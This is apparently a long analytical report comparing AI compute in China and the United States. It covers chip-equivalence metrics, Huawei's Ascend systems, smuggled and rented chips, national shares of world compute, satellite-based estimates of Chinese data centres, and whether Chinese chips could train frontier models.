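Weighting by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed also makes Huawei look stronger against Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2026 gap with Nvidia would be 71 times by bandwidth and nearly 200 times by arithmetic speed. In 2028, the gap would be 32 times by bandwidth and about 100 times by arithmetic speed.

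Totals based on bandwidth instead of speed can be harder to estimate, and they leave out some chips' bandwidth. Nvidia's financial reports combine sales of the H100 and H200. This doesn't affect an H100e total, because the two chips are equally fast. But their bandwidth differs by nearly half, so Epoch AI has to model how quickly customers moved from one to the other. The measure also fails for chips that don't use HBM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites Groq's LPU, which keeps its memory on the processor itself. It has no HBM bandwidth but can move data at 150 TB/s, nearly 19 times as fast as the B300.

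### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which combines these limits into one measure for one kind of work. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the users are AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks in many steps (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

An agent's requests are unusual because each adds only a little new text to a long history. The index assumes that the model already has 262,000 tokens of history in its cache and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade report. Storing and rereading that much history takes a lot of memory, and the model is usually spread over several chips. The index therefore depends on memory size, memory bandwidth, the links between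 chips and support for low-precision arithmetic, as well as speed.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while the chips' combined peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times. Each unit of 8-bit speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

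Blackwell chips caused most of the difference. They made up about 73% of the world's agent capacity by mid-2026 but 50% of its 8-bit speed. On the index, a GB300 (a B300-class chip built into a rack of 72) has eight times the capacity of an H200, but its 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times as high.

The index and Grunewald's inference weighting both measure the ability to run models, but they move China's total in opposite directions. How many B300s an H200 replaces depends on the measure:

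| Measure | One H200 in B300s | 100,000 H200s in B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 0.60 | 60,000 |
| 8-bit speed | 0.40 | 40,000 |
| 4-bit speed | 0.15 | 15,000 |
| Inference Performance Index | 0.13 | 12,500 |

Older chips can be good value for short conversations with a modest number of users but poor value for agents. Agents are a growing part of AI use, so a count in H100e may overstate how useful a stock of Hopper chips will be for the work companies most want to do.

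The index is a calculation, though, and leaves out software and the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The comparisons between chips would still hold if every chip fell short by the same factor, but a chip with weaker software could fall short by more.

Measurements on real systems suggest that the Blackwell advantage is at least as large as the index implies. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can support at a required speed. Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, gives the results per megawatt of power:

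| System | Agents per megawatt |
|---|---|
| GB300, in linked racks of 72 | 61,354 |
| B300, in single servers | 21,053 |
| AMD MI355X | 3,551 |
| H200 | 2,594 |

Linking 72 B300-class chips in a rack nearly triples what they can do per megawatt. The GB300 rack supports 24 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, and the gap per chip is larger because a GB300 uses more power. NVIDIA reports an advantage of up to 20 times on the same benchmark under a different speed requirement. The ratios depend on this requirement because an older chip that can barely meet it has to serve very few agents at a time.

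Growth in agent capacity may slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the stock. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's move from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin generation to bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip, much less than the move from Hopper to Blackwell.

### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

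To test Huang's argument that cheap energy makes up for weak chips, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries that each have 2 million H100e. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few tightly linked data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 are of the newest kind, spread across several clusters. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of frontier models, because the weaker chips are worse in number format, memory bandwidth and networking.

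The objection about number formats holds for most of the chips China has. Blackwells gain a lot of speed by computing with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, while older chips gain nothing. ChinaTalk is right about this, although it describes the formats as four and eight "digits". They are binary digits, so an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Huawei has partly addressed the objection with the Ascend 950, which has a 4-bit mode, but the B300's 4-bit mode is 6.75 times as fast.

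The objection about memory is weaker than it looks, because ChinaTalk compares the bandwidth of single chips. If two countries have equal H100e totals, the one with weaker chips has more of them, and usually more total memory bandwidth. Per H100e, a B300 has 3.2 TB/s, a 910C 4.2, a 950DT 8 and an H20 about 27. If only half of the 6.5 million older chips in Huaweiopolis were H20s, those H20s alone would have 13 million TB/s. Nvidiana would have at most about 11 million, even if all its newest chips were Rubins with 22 TB/s each and the rest were as good as H100s.

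To use all that bandwidth, Huaweiopolis would have to spread each model over more chips, which would then need to exchange more data. The argument therefore depends mainly on the network. ChinaTalk notes that eight B200s can read from their own memory at 64 TB/s but exchange data with each other at only 14.4 TB/s. No link between chips is as fast as a chip's own memory, so work that a strong chip does internally slows down when several weak chips share it.

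### Huawei's reply

Huawei's answer is to make the group of closely linked chips much larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, call such a group a domain and describe its chips as behaving more like one giant system. Nvidia's standard domain is a rack of 72 chips, the NVL72. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Multiplying the figures for each chip gives these totals:

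| | Nvidia rack, 72 B300-class chips | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 180 PFLOP/s | 289 PFLOP/s | 1.6 |
| 4-bit speed | 972 PFLOP/s | no 4-bit mode | – |
| Memory | 20.7 TB | 49.2 TB | 2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Links, one direction | 65 TB/s | 154 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Power of the chips | 86 kW | 269 kW | 3.1 |

As a system, CloudMatrix beats the Nvidia rack on everything except 4-bit speed and power. It uses about twice as much power for each 16-bit operation, before counting the optical equipment that connects its racks. This may be acceptable in a country with power to spare, so Huang's energy argument is a valid reply to the objection about inefficiency.

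The network objection is also much weaker within CloudMatrix's 384 chips. Epoch AI reports that they can all send data at full speed at the same time, as in Nvidia's rack. Each chip's links are less than half as fast as a Blackwell's, but its arithmetic is slower by an even larger factor, so CloudMatrix has more link capacity per operation. Linking more chips this way also keeps more traffic off the slower network outside. Data that leaves an Nvidia rack travels at 100 GB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed inside.

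The larger systems that follow make more compromises. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s and has as much 8-bit speed as about 23 current-generation Nvidia racks. Huawei can't give that many chips full-speed links to one another, so it joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the full system. Traffic between distant chips has to cross shared connections that may be congested.

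The advertised 1 TB/s is how fast each chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei doesn't publish the figures that would show how much more slowly, such as how fast one half of the system can send data to the other.

How much the compromise matters depends on the work. It matters less when running a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are spread over many chips, with only a few on each. The chips then exchange very large numbers of tiny messages. According to Huawei, 96% of them are two bytes long, so sending many messages per second matters more than having a wide connection. Training runs that use many thousands of chips also depend on whether the software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

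### Software and breakdowns

ChinaTalk's remaining objection is that chips training one model have to stay in step. If updates arrive late, the run can become unstable or fail. This coordination depends heavily on software, and Huawei's is weaker than Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman say developers often describe CANN, Huawei's software for programming its Ascend chips, as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, is more than a decade older. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascends even with Huawei's engineers helping.

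It is harder to establish how much the software slows the chips down. In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% based on the chips' specifications. Blablová and Rahman take this as 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, which would mean the 910C was running at about 80% of its own peak. That would be better than the 70 to 75% that SemiAnalysis measured on the H100, so DeepSeek more likely meant 60% of what an H100 achieves in practice. In that case the 910C was running at 56 to 60% of its peak. Counting each 910C as 0.6 H100e instead of 0.77 would reduce ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million by about 110,000, or 4%.

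Software can make a larger difference than that, even on Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. A comparison of two chips therefore depends partly on how much work engineers have put into the software for each.

DeepSeek recently raised the Ascend 950DT's decode speed from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per chip, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. It did this by rewriting its software and spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32. The 950DT has 17% of a GB200's peak 8-bit speed, but it now delivers about 30% of the GB200's decode output at the same response speed. Its prefill speed is about a third of Blackwell's, at 26,030 tokens per second against 77,740.

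These results go against Epoch AI's expectation that weaker software makes the gap wider in practice than on paper. They support the case for using many weak chips, at least for inference. But the workload suited the Ascend. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) says the figures cover two hours of live traffic in which 97% of the input was already in the cache, so the chips had little arithmetic to do. DeepSeek also designed the model with Huawei's systems in mind. Training is a harder test because it needs more arithmetic and long uninterrupted runs.

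Breakdowns are part of the reason. Suppose that a chip and its links fail on average once in five years. A group of 72 chips would then have a failure about every 25 days, 384 chips about every 5 days, and 8,192 chips about every 5 hours. The ratios are the same for any failure rate. Training software has to save its progress regularly and restart after a failure, which takes more time the more chips a run uses. Epoch AI says large domains also need many more switches and optical modules, so they fail more often than a single rack. Even Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip Blackwell racks.

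Huawei's reply doesn't address the shortage of components. A CloudMatrix 384 needs 3,072 stacks of HBM, compared with 576 for an Nvidia rack. Huawei uses more than three times as many stacks per unit of 16-bit speed, even though HBM limits its production.

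## Which chips count as China's, and what is its share of the world total?

At the end of 2025, China had somewhere between 5% and 14% of the world's AI compute, depending mainly on which chips count as Chinese. For example, ByteDance rents a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, from Oracle. Researchers could reasonably credit its chips to Malaysia because they are located there, to the United States because Oracle owns them, or to China because ByteDance uses them.

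The same ambiguity affects the whole AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count nine positions in the chain for companies headquartered in Switzerland but only one for activity located there. They add that neither kind of link shows that a government controls the activity. The US government can press Oracle to cut ByteDance off in Johor, but it has no such leverage over smuggled chips in a Chinese data centre.

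### Location, ownership and use

ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100e includes 1.03 million that Chinese companies use abroad, which leaves about 1.8 million inside China. The table compares three ways of counting China's chips against a world stock of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| What counts as China's | H100e | Share of the world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought openly, in Epoch AI's count | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
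| All chips located in China, including smuggled ones | 1.8 million | 9% |
| All chips that Chinese companies use, including those abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

ChinaTalk describes its total as about an eighth of the world's compute, but 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh.

Comparing the 14% with an American share can count some chips twice. The chips abroad are about 5% of the world stock, and the American total also includes those that American cloud companies own. Not all the chips abroad are American-owned; Tencent, for example, rents from a Japanese company. ChinaTalk's figure for chips abroad includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves, which also belong in a count of Chinese-owned chips.

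Epoch AI's figures imply a total close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e inside China. It calls its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e "roughly a third" of China's total, which implies about 2 million. Another comparison in the same study implies 1.1 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, for a total of 1.8 million.

This agreement is partly luck, because two differences between the estimates almost cancel. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling is about 208,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, but ChinaTalk includes about 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers, which Epoch AI doesn't track. Combining the higher smuggling estimate with the wider list of designers gives 2.0 million H100e, or 10% of the world stock.

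### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about 5 million H100e, more than twice the compute of all the chips in China. It puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5% and reports that this share has fallen over time.

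No public register lists who owns which chips, so Epoch AI works mostly from sellers' revenue. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums are easy to assign, because until the end of 2025 those companies kept the chips they designed. Nvidia says its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, which give Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Meta 11% in 2024. It then adds 3 to 6% to their chip counts, because big buyers pay less per chip.

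Epoch AI's total for China consists of sales of the chips Nvidia and AMD made for the Chinese market, an assumed 10 to 20% of early A100 sales, and every Ascend chip Huawei made. Epoch AI assumes Huawei sold all of its Ascends, though it says this may be wrong. It counts smuggled chips separately.

The 71% leaves out CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips and had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and xAI, which had about 550,000. Adding them brings the share held by American companies to about 78%. Most of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies and national projects in many countries, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them.

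Epoch AI also doesn't record where the owners keep their chips. This makes little difference for China, because Epoch AI thinks most Chinese-owned chips are in China and knows of no large American cloud company that has put its own AI chips there. It matters more for the United States, because American companies run many data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate the American share by location at 72%, which is plausibly six points below the share by ownership.

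Juniewicz found $3.2 billion of servers that appear in China's customs records but not in Malaysia's. A researcher who relied on Malaysia's records would count them as still in Malaysia. If they all held smuggled AI chips, that would shift up to 1% of the world stock from China's total to Malaysia's.

### Why older shares were higher

Estimates from 2025 gave China a larger share. Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put it at about 15%. Epoch AI assigned clusters to countries by location and warned that location doesn't determine who uses them.

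The main problem is that Epoch AI's cluster data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, according to its documentation as reported in Tech Jacks Solutions' news brief *Epoch AI*. A country's share calculated from these data is accurate only if the researchers found about the same fraction of capacity in every country. If they found 15% of the capacity outside China, for example, they would have had to find about 27% of China's for a true Chinese share of 9% to appear as 15%.

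Epoch AI's cluster data could have missed even more compute elsewhere than in China, although China is the more secretive country. American cloud companies spread millions of chips over many data centres and have little reason to announce each one. The Chinese data is also incomplete. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its figures as lower bounds, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information. Part of the difference may also reflect a real change, since China's share fell during 2025.

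RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the world total and China 12% in spring 2025. It says the United States has "roughly 10 times" as much compute as China, but its percentages give a ratio of 6.4. RAND also estimated that the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC had the computing power of about 1 million H100s. A year later, ChinaTalk counted finished Ascends equivalent to only 0.7 million H100s, so RAND's 12% was too high if it included all those dies.

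### Errors in comparing countries

Sales figures include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers, and the chips may take months to reach a working data centre. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, for example, had installed 781,000 of its 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, leaving about 8% uninstalled.

The lag between delivery and installation matters most when someone divides an installed total by a delivered one. China's official figure for the end of 2025, which in principle covers installed capacity, is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, assuming it refers to 16-bit speed. That is 8% of the 20 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide, but 10 to 13% of the 12 to 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running.

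Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts chips that have worn out. This could slightly overstate China's share, because its stock is older. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 1.6 million H100e before 2024, or 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. China's legal purchases before 2024 were about 217,000 H100e, or 12% of the chips in the country. Even if all pre-2024 chips worldwide had failed, China's share would fall only from 9.1% to 8.7%.

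Mismatched dates cause larger errors in China's share. Epoch AI's world total was over 15 million H100e in January 2026 and 20 million by April. The January figure probably left out the last quarter of 2025. Dividing China's 1.8 million by the first total gives 12%, and by the second 9%.

Epoch AI has estimated that the stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 35% a quarter, and that it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, or about 27% a quarter. It reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than ChinaTalk's count of all the AI chips in China.

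Epoch AI's world total also leaves out some makers. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so ChinaTalk's share counts chips from Alibaba, Cambricon and others in the numerator but not in the denominator. Adding their 204,000 H100e to the world total barely changes the share. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's own chips too, which number in the hundreds of thousands.

The last problem is how to add uncertain numbers. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, is what you get by adding the low ends of its four ranges (for legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese designs and chips used abroad) and then the high ends:

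- low: 395,000 + 194,000 + 560,000 + 600,000 ≈ 1.75 million
- high: 570,000 + 1,345,000 + 1,100,000 + 1,800,000 ≈ 4.8 million

That would be a 90% range only if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4 million. For the three parts inside China, the same method gives 1.3 to 2.7 million.

Adding the four medians also slightly understates the total. The smuggling and rental estimates have long upper tails, which raise the median of the combined total to about 2.9 million. The difference hardly matters because nobody knows the components to within 100,000.

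### The ratio between the United States and China

The table compares the shares at the end of 2025. It gives ranges because the Chinese figures are much more uncertain than the American ones.

| Basis | United States | China | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | 72% | 9–10% | 7 to 8 | 5 to 11 |
| Chips that each country's companies own, including smuggled ones | 78% | about 9% | 9 | 6 to 11 |
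| Chips that each country's companies use | 73–78% | 14% | 5 | 4 to 7 |

The American figure for use is rough. It is the share of chips that American companies own, minus up to 5 points for those that Chinese companies rent. Companies from other countries also rent chips from American companies, so the true ratio may be a little lower.

Leaving out smuggled chips would raise the ownership ratio to about 14. That figure is a fair comparison of what the two countries' companies have bought openly, but not of everything they have. The defensible ratios therefore lie between about 4 and 11, and the choice of definition affects the ratio about as much as the uncertainty in the counts does.

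Huang's "100x" is far outside that range. American companies owned about 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 100x gap would mean China had only about 156,000. The H20s that Nvidia legally sold there come to 224,000, not counting Ascend or smuggled chips.

The gap has probably widened during 2026. If the world stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 41 million H100e by the end of September. China's official total for that date is equivalent to 2.6 million H100s, or about 6%. Since that figure covers installed chips and the world stock covers delivered ones, 6% is probably a little low. With the American share still at 72%, the ratio by location would be about 11. (Epoch AI published its 10% for China in October 2026, but 10% of 41 million would be about 4 million, well above the official total, so that share fits the end of 2025 better.)

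Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs system. Counting the 600,000 H200s waiting there as Chinese would raise the share to almost 8% and lower the ratio to about 9.

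## Could the chips in China train a frontier model?

If all 1.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025 could have worked on one job, they would have finished a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine days. A run matching the highest guess for Mythos, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would have taken 24 days. But the chips vary in type and are spread across many sites and owners. Whether China could train such a model depends on how many suitable chips one developer can link together, and for how long.

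At 35% of its peak 16-bit speed, roughly the utilisation DeepSeek reached with V3, an H100 does about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. This gives a simple conversion:

H100e needed = training compute ÷ (3 × 10¹⁹ × days)

| Run | H100e for 100 days | Share of the chips in China, end of 2025 | Share of China's official total, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, low figure for Mythos | 33,000 | 2% | 1% |
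| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 6% | 4% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4 | 167,000 | 9% | 6% |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, high guess for Mythos | 435,000 | 24% | 17% |

A developer that can wait 200 days needs half as many chips. Some recent estimates of China's compute would make the shares smaller still. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at 4.6 million H100e, about 1 million of it abroad, according to ServerNews. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100e, a fifth of the total, which implies a total of about 6 million.

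By any of these counts, China has enough chips in total, but far fewer of any one good training chip. For example, Chinese companies legally bought 116,000 H800s. If a single developer had owned all of them and linked them in one cluster, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 145 days.

### How big the sites are

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of a data centre that Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the researchers used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment outside each building. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the researchers could estimate the power supply from the amount of heat the equipment could remove. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation.

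Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives evidence on whether each building was running. Moving fan blades leave coloured traces in satellite images, so the researchers could tell when the cooling towers were on. They also looked for water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. Three buildings were running by August 2026, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs drawing 170 megawatts. These chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

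As checks on the power estimate, Xataka reports that the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230. Epoch AI's cooling estimate is 286 megawatts for four buildings, one of them not yet running. The step from power to chips is weaker because Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the whole Horinger development zone. The three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full, and about 53,000 if only half were.

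Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that site at 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts, or about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger. China could probably supply the extra electricity needed to match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, but Huawei could not supply the chips. Matching it would take about 1.5 million of them, more than twice as many as Huawei had shipped by early 2026.

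China has a bigger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, has 123,000 H100e. This figure is less certain than Horinger's because Epoch AI calls ByteDance's role speculative and assumes that each building started running three months after construction finished. If the chips are all 910Cs, as Epoch AI thinks, the campus holds about 160,000 of them, or roughly a quarter of all those Huawei had made by the end of 2025.

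The table shows how long each run would take if it used a whole site at 35% utilisation. It includes the campus in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, which runs Nvidia H20s and uses as much power as Horinger but has less than half the compute.

| Site | H100e | Power (MW) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 | 105 days | 520 days | 1,360 days |
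| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 41 days | 205 days | 540 days |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | 27 days | 135 days | 355 days |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 3 days | 15 days | 39 days |

Either Horinger or Ulanqab could easily handle a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take four to seven months, which is long but possible. The largest run would take a year or more. Epoch AI thinks that if a run would take longer than about nine months, a developer does better to wait for improved chips.

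Horinger was much smaller when Huang made his claim. In April 2026 only one building was running, with about 19,000 H100e, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run there would have taken almost six months. If Epoch AI is right, Ulanqab had already reached its present size.

Both sites are growing, but so are the American ones. Epoch AI expects Ulanqab to have 388,000 H100e by September 2027, enough to complete the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in under four months. It also finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest that month was a Google site with about 80,000 H100e, a size Horinger reached two years later.

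The sites that Chinese companies rent abroad may be better suited to a large run. According to ChinaTalk, data centres in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold 94% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants, an average of more than 200,000 H100e each. A site of that size could complete a 5 × 10²⁶ run in under three months. Chinese developers may lose much of this capacity under the American rental rule of November 2026.

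### Many owners, many kinds of chip

The calculations above assume that one developer has a whole site to itself, but few Chinese developers do. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory do 10²⁸ FLOP a year, about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. They still doubted that this was enough to train leading models, because dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the compute went to inference, and large Ascend clusters had a record of low utilisation. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also describes Chinese industrial policy as distributing chips inefficiently among companies.

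DeepSeek is an example of how small one developer's share of China's chips can be. According to a leaked transcript examined in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. If these are Ascend 950s, they equal about 8,000 H100e, and a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on them would take 14 months. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips but has not said how many.

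ChinaTalk tries to exclude scattered chips by counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which it calls "frontier-usable". That threshold is low. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would take more than four years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, so many of the clusters it counts could not train a frontier model on their own.

Developers could try to join distant sites. The easiest way is to have each site work on different text and combine the results after every step. The published settings for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, imply that a step took between four and five seconds on 8,192 chips. To train such a model across two sites, each site would have to send the other about 270 GB per step, at two bytes per parameter. Doing that in half a second would require a connection of over 4 terabits per second in each direction. The signal delay over 2,000 km of fibre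 is only about a hundredth of a second, so bandwidth is a bigger obstacle than distance.

China has built a network for computing across distant data centres. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*, a vendor's blog post, says the network spans about 2,000 km and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if the efficiency figure is accurate for the jobs the operators tried, it doesn't show that the network could carry a frontier run, which would exchange far more data.

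Mixing different makes of chip in one run is harder still. According to Cunningham, chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other designers use different software, communication systems and number formats, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makes. Scattered chips are still useful for smaller jobs such as experiments, evaluations and inference. They can also handle much of the computation in reinforcement learning, because many copies of the model can generate answers independently, so a company can keep its best cluster free for pre-training.

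### Training on Chinese chips

Most of the compute at Horinger, and probably at Ulanqab, comes from Ascends, so the estimates for those sites depend on how well Ascends can train large models. Chinese developers have had little practice training models on them. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips. The first of these models reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024.

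Huawei has published the most detail. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that Huawei trained the model of the same name on 13.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with 8,192 Ascend chips. It gives a utilisation of over 50%, higher than DeepSeek achieved on H800s. If the chips were 910Bs, the cluster was equivalent to only about 3,000 H100s and the run took about 80 days. Huawei sells the chips and the system, so it has a strong incentive to present the run favourably.

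Pangu Ultra is also easier to train than most of its rivals, because it uses every parameter on every token. Chips training a mixture-of-experts model have to exchange many more messages. Huawei trained one of those too, and reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that it performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on tests of knowledge. Cunningham cites 30% utilisation for a Huawei run on about 6,000 Ascends, probably this one.

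In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan made the largest claim, that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. About 48 billion parameters are active for each token on average, and Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens. From these figures, Cunningham estimates that training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is no more than Pangu Ultra used, although Meituan's cluster was much larger.

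Meituan didn't name the chip, but said that memory was the main bottleneck and that each chip had less than an H800's 80 GB. That rules out the 910C and the Ascend 950, and Cunningham concludes that the chips were 910Bs or something similar. If so, the cluster was equivalent to fewer than 20,000 H100s and the run took about 33 days.

Cunningham finds Meituan's account feasible and consistent, but outsiders can't verify it. Meituan says it finished the run without going back to an earlier saved version, but doesn't disclose its utilisation or how much time it lost to failures. Beijing urges companies to adopt Chinese chips, which gives Meituan a reason to publicise a success with them. On independent benchmarks, the model scores level with smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

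Cunningham's estimate for LongCat assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed while training. It also implies that the cluster made progress only about 60% of the time, because of failures and restarts. Together, these come to about 18% of peak. The range of utilisation from 18% to 50% makes a large difference at Horinger:

| Utilisation at Horinger | Basis | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
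|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Cunningham's estimate for LongCat | 80 days | 400 days | 1,040 days |
| 35% | DeepSeek-V3 on H800s | 41 days | 205 days | 540 days |
| 50% | Huawei's figure for Pangu Ultra | 29 days | 145 days | 375 days |

The lower end is probably more realistic for a frontier model, since most are now mixture-of-experts models and bigger clusters fail more often. Cunningham also estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training in practice as a 910C or 950DT. Its rated performance is only about three times the 910C's and five times the 950DT's, so H100e totals overstate how much training Ascends can do.

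The public record shows that Chinese developers can train models with about 10²⁵ FLOP on Chinese chips. The lowest figure for Mythos is ten times that.

### What the leading Chinese models ran on

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger version, which works out to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, three times as much as for V3.

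DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascends, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support the model, but running a model on a chip is different from training it there. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek's Ascends could handle much of the post-training but finds no evidence that they did the pre-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a Huawei SuperPOD, which supports the claim about post-training.

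In February 2026, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that US officials make a similar allegation about Moonshot's model, and say the company both bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign clouds. The officials have published no proof, and they have an interest in showing that Chinese success depends on American chips.

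ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese developers carry the "fingerprint" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that nearly every major laboratory had used Nvidia chips in training, although it found no sign of the hardware used for more than 40% of the models it examined.

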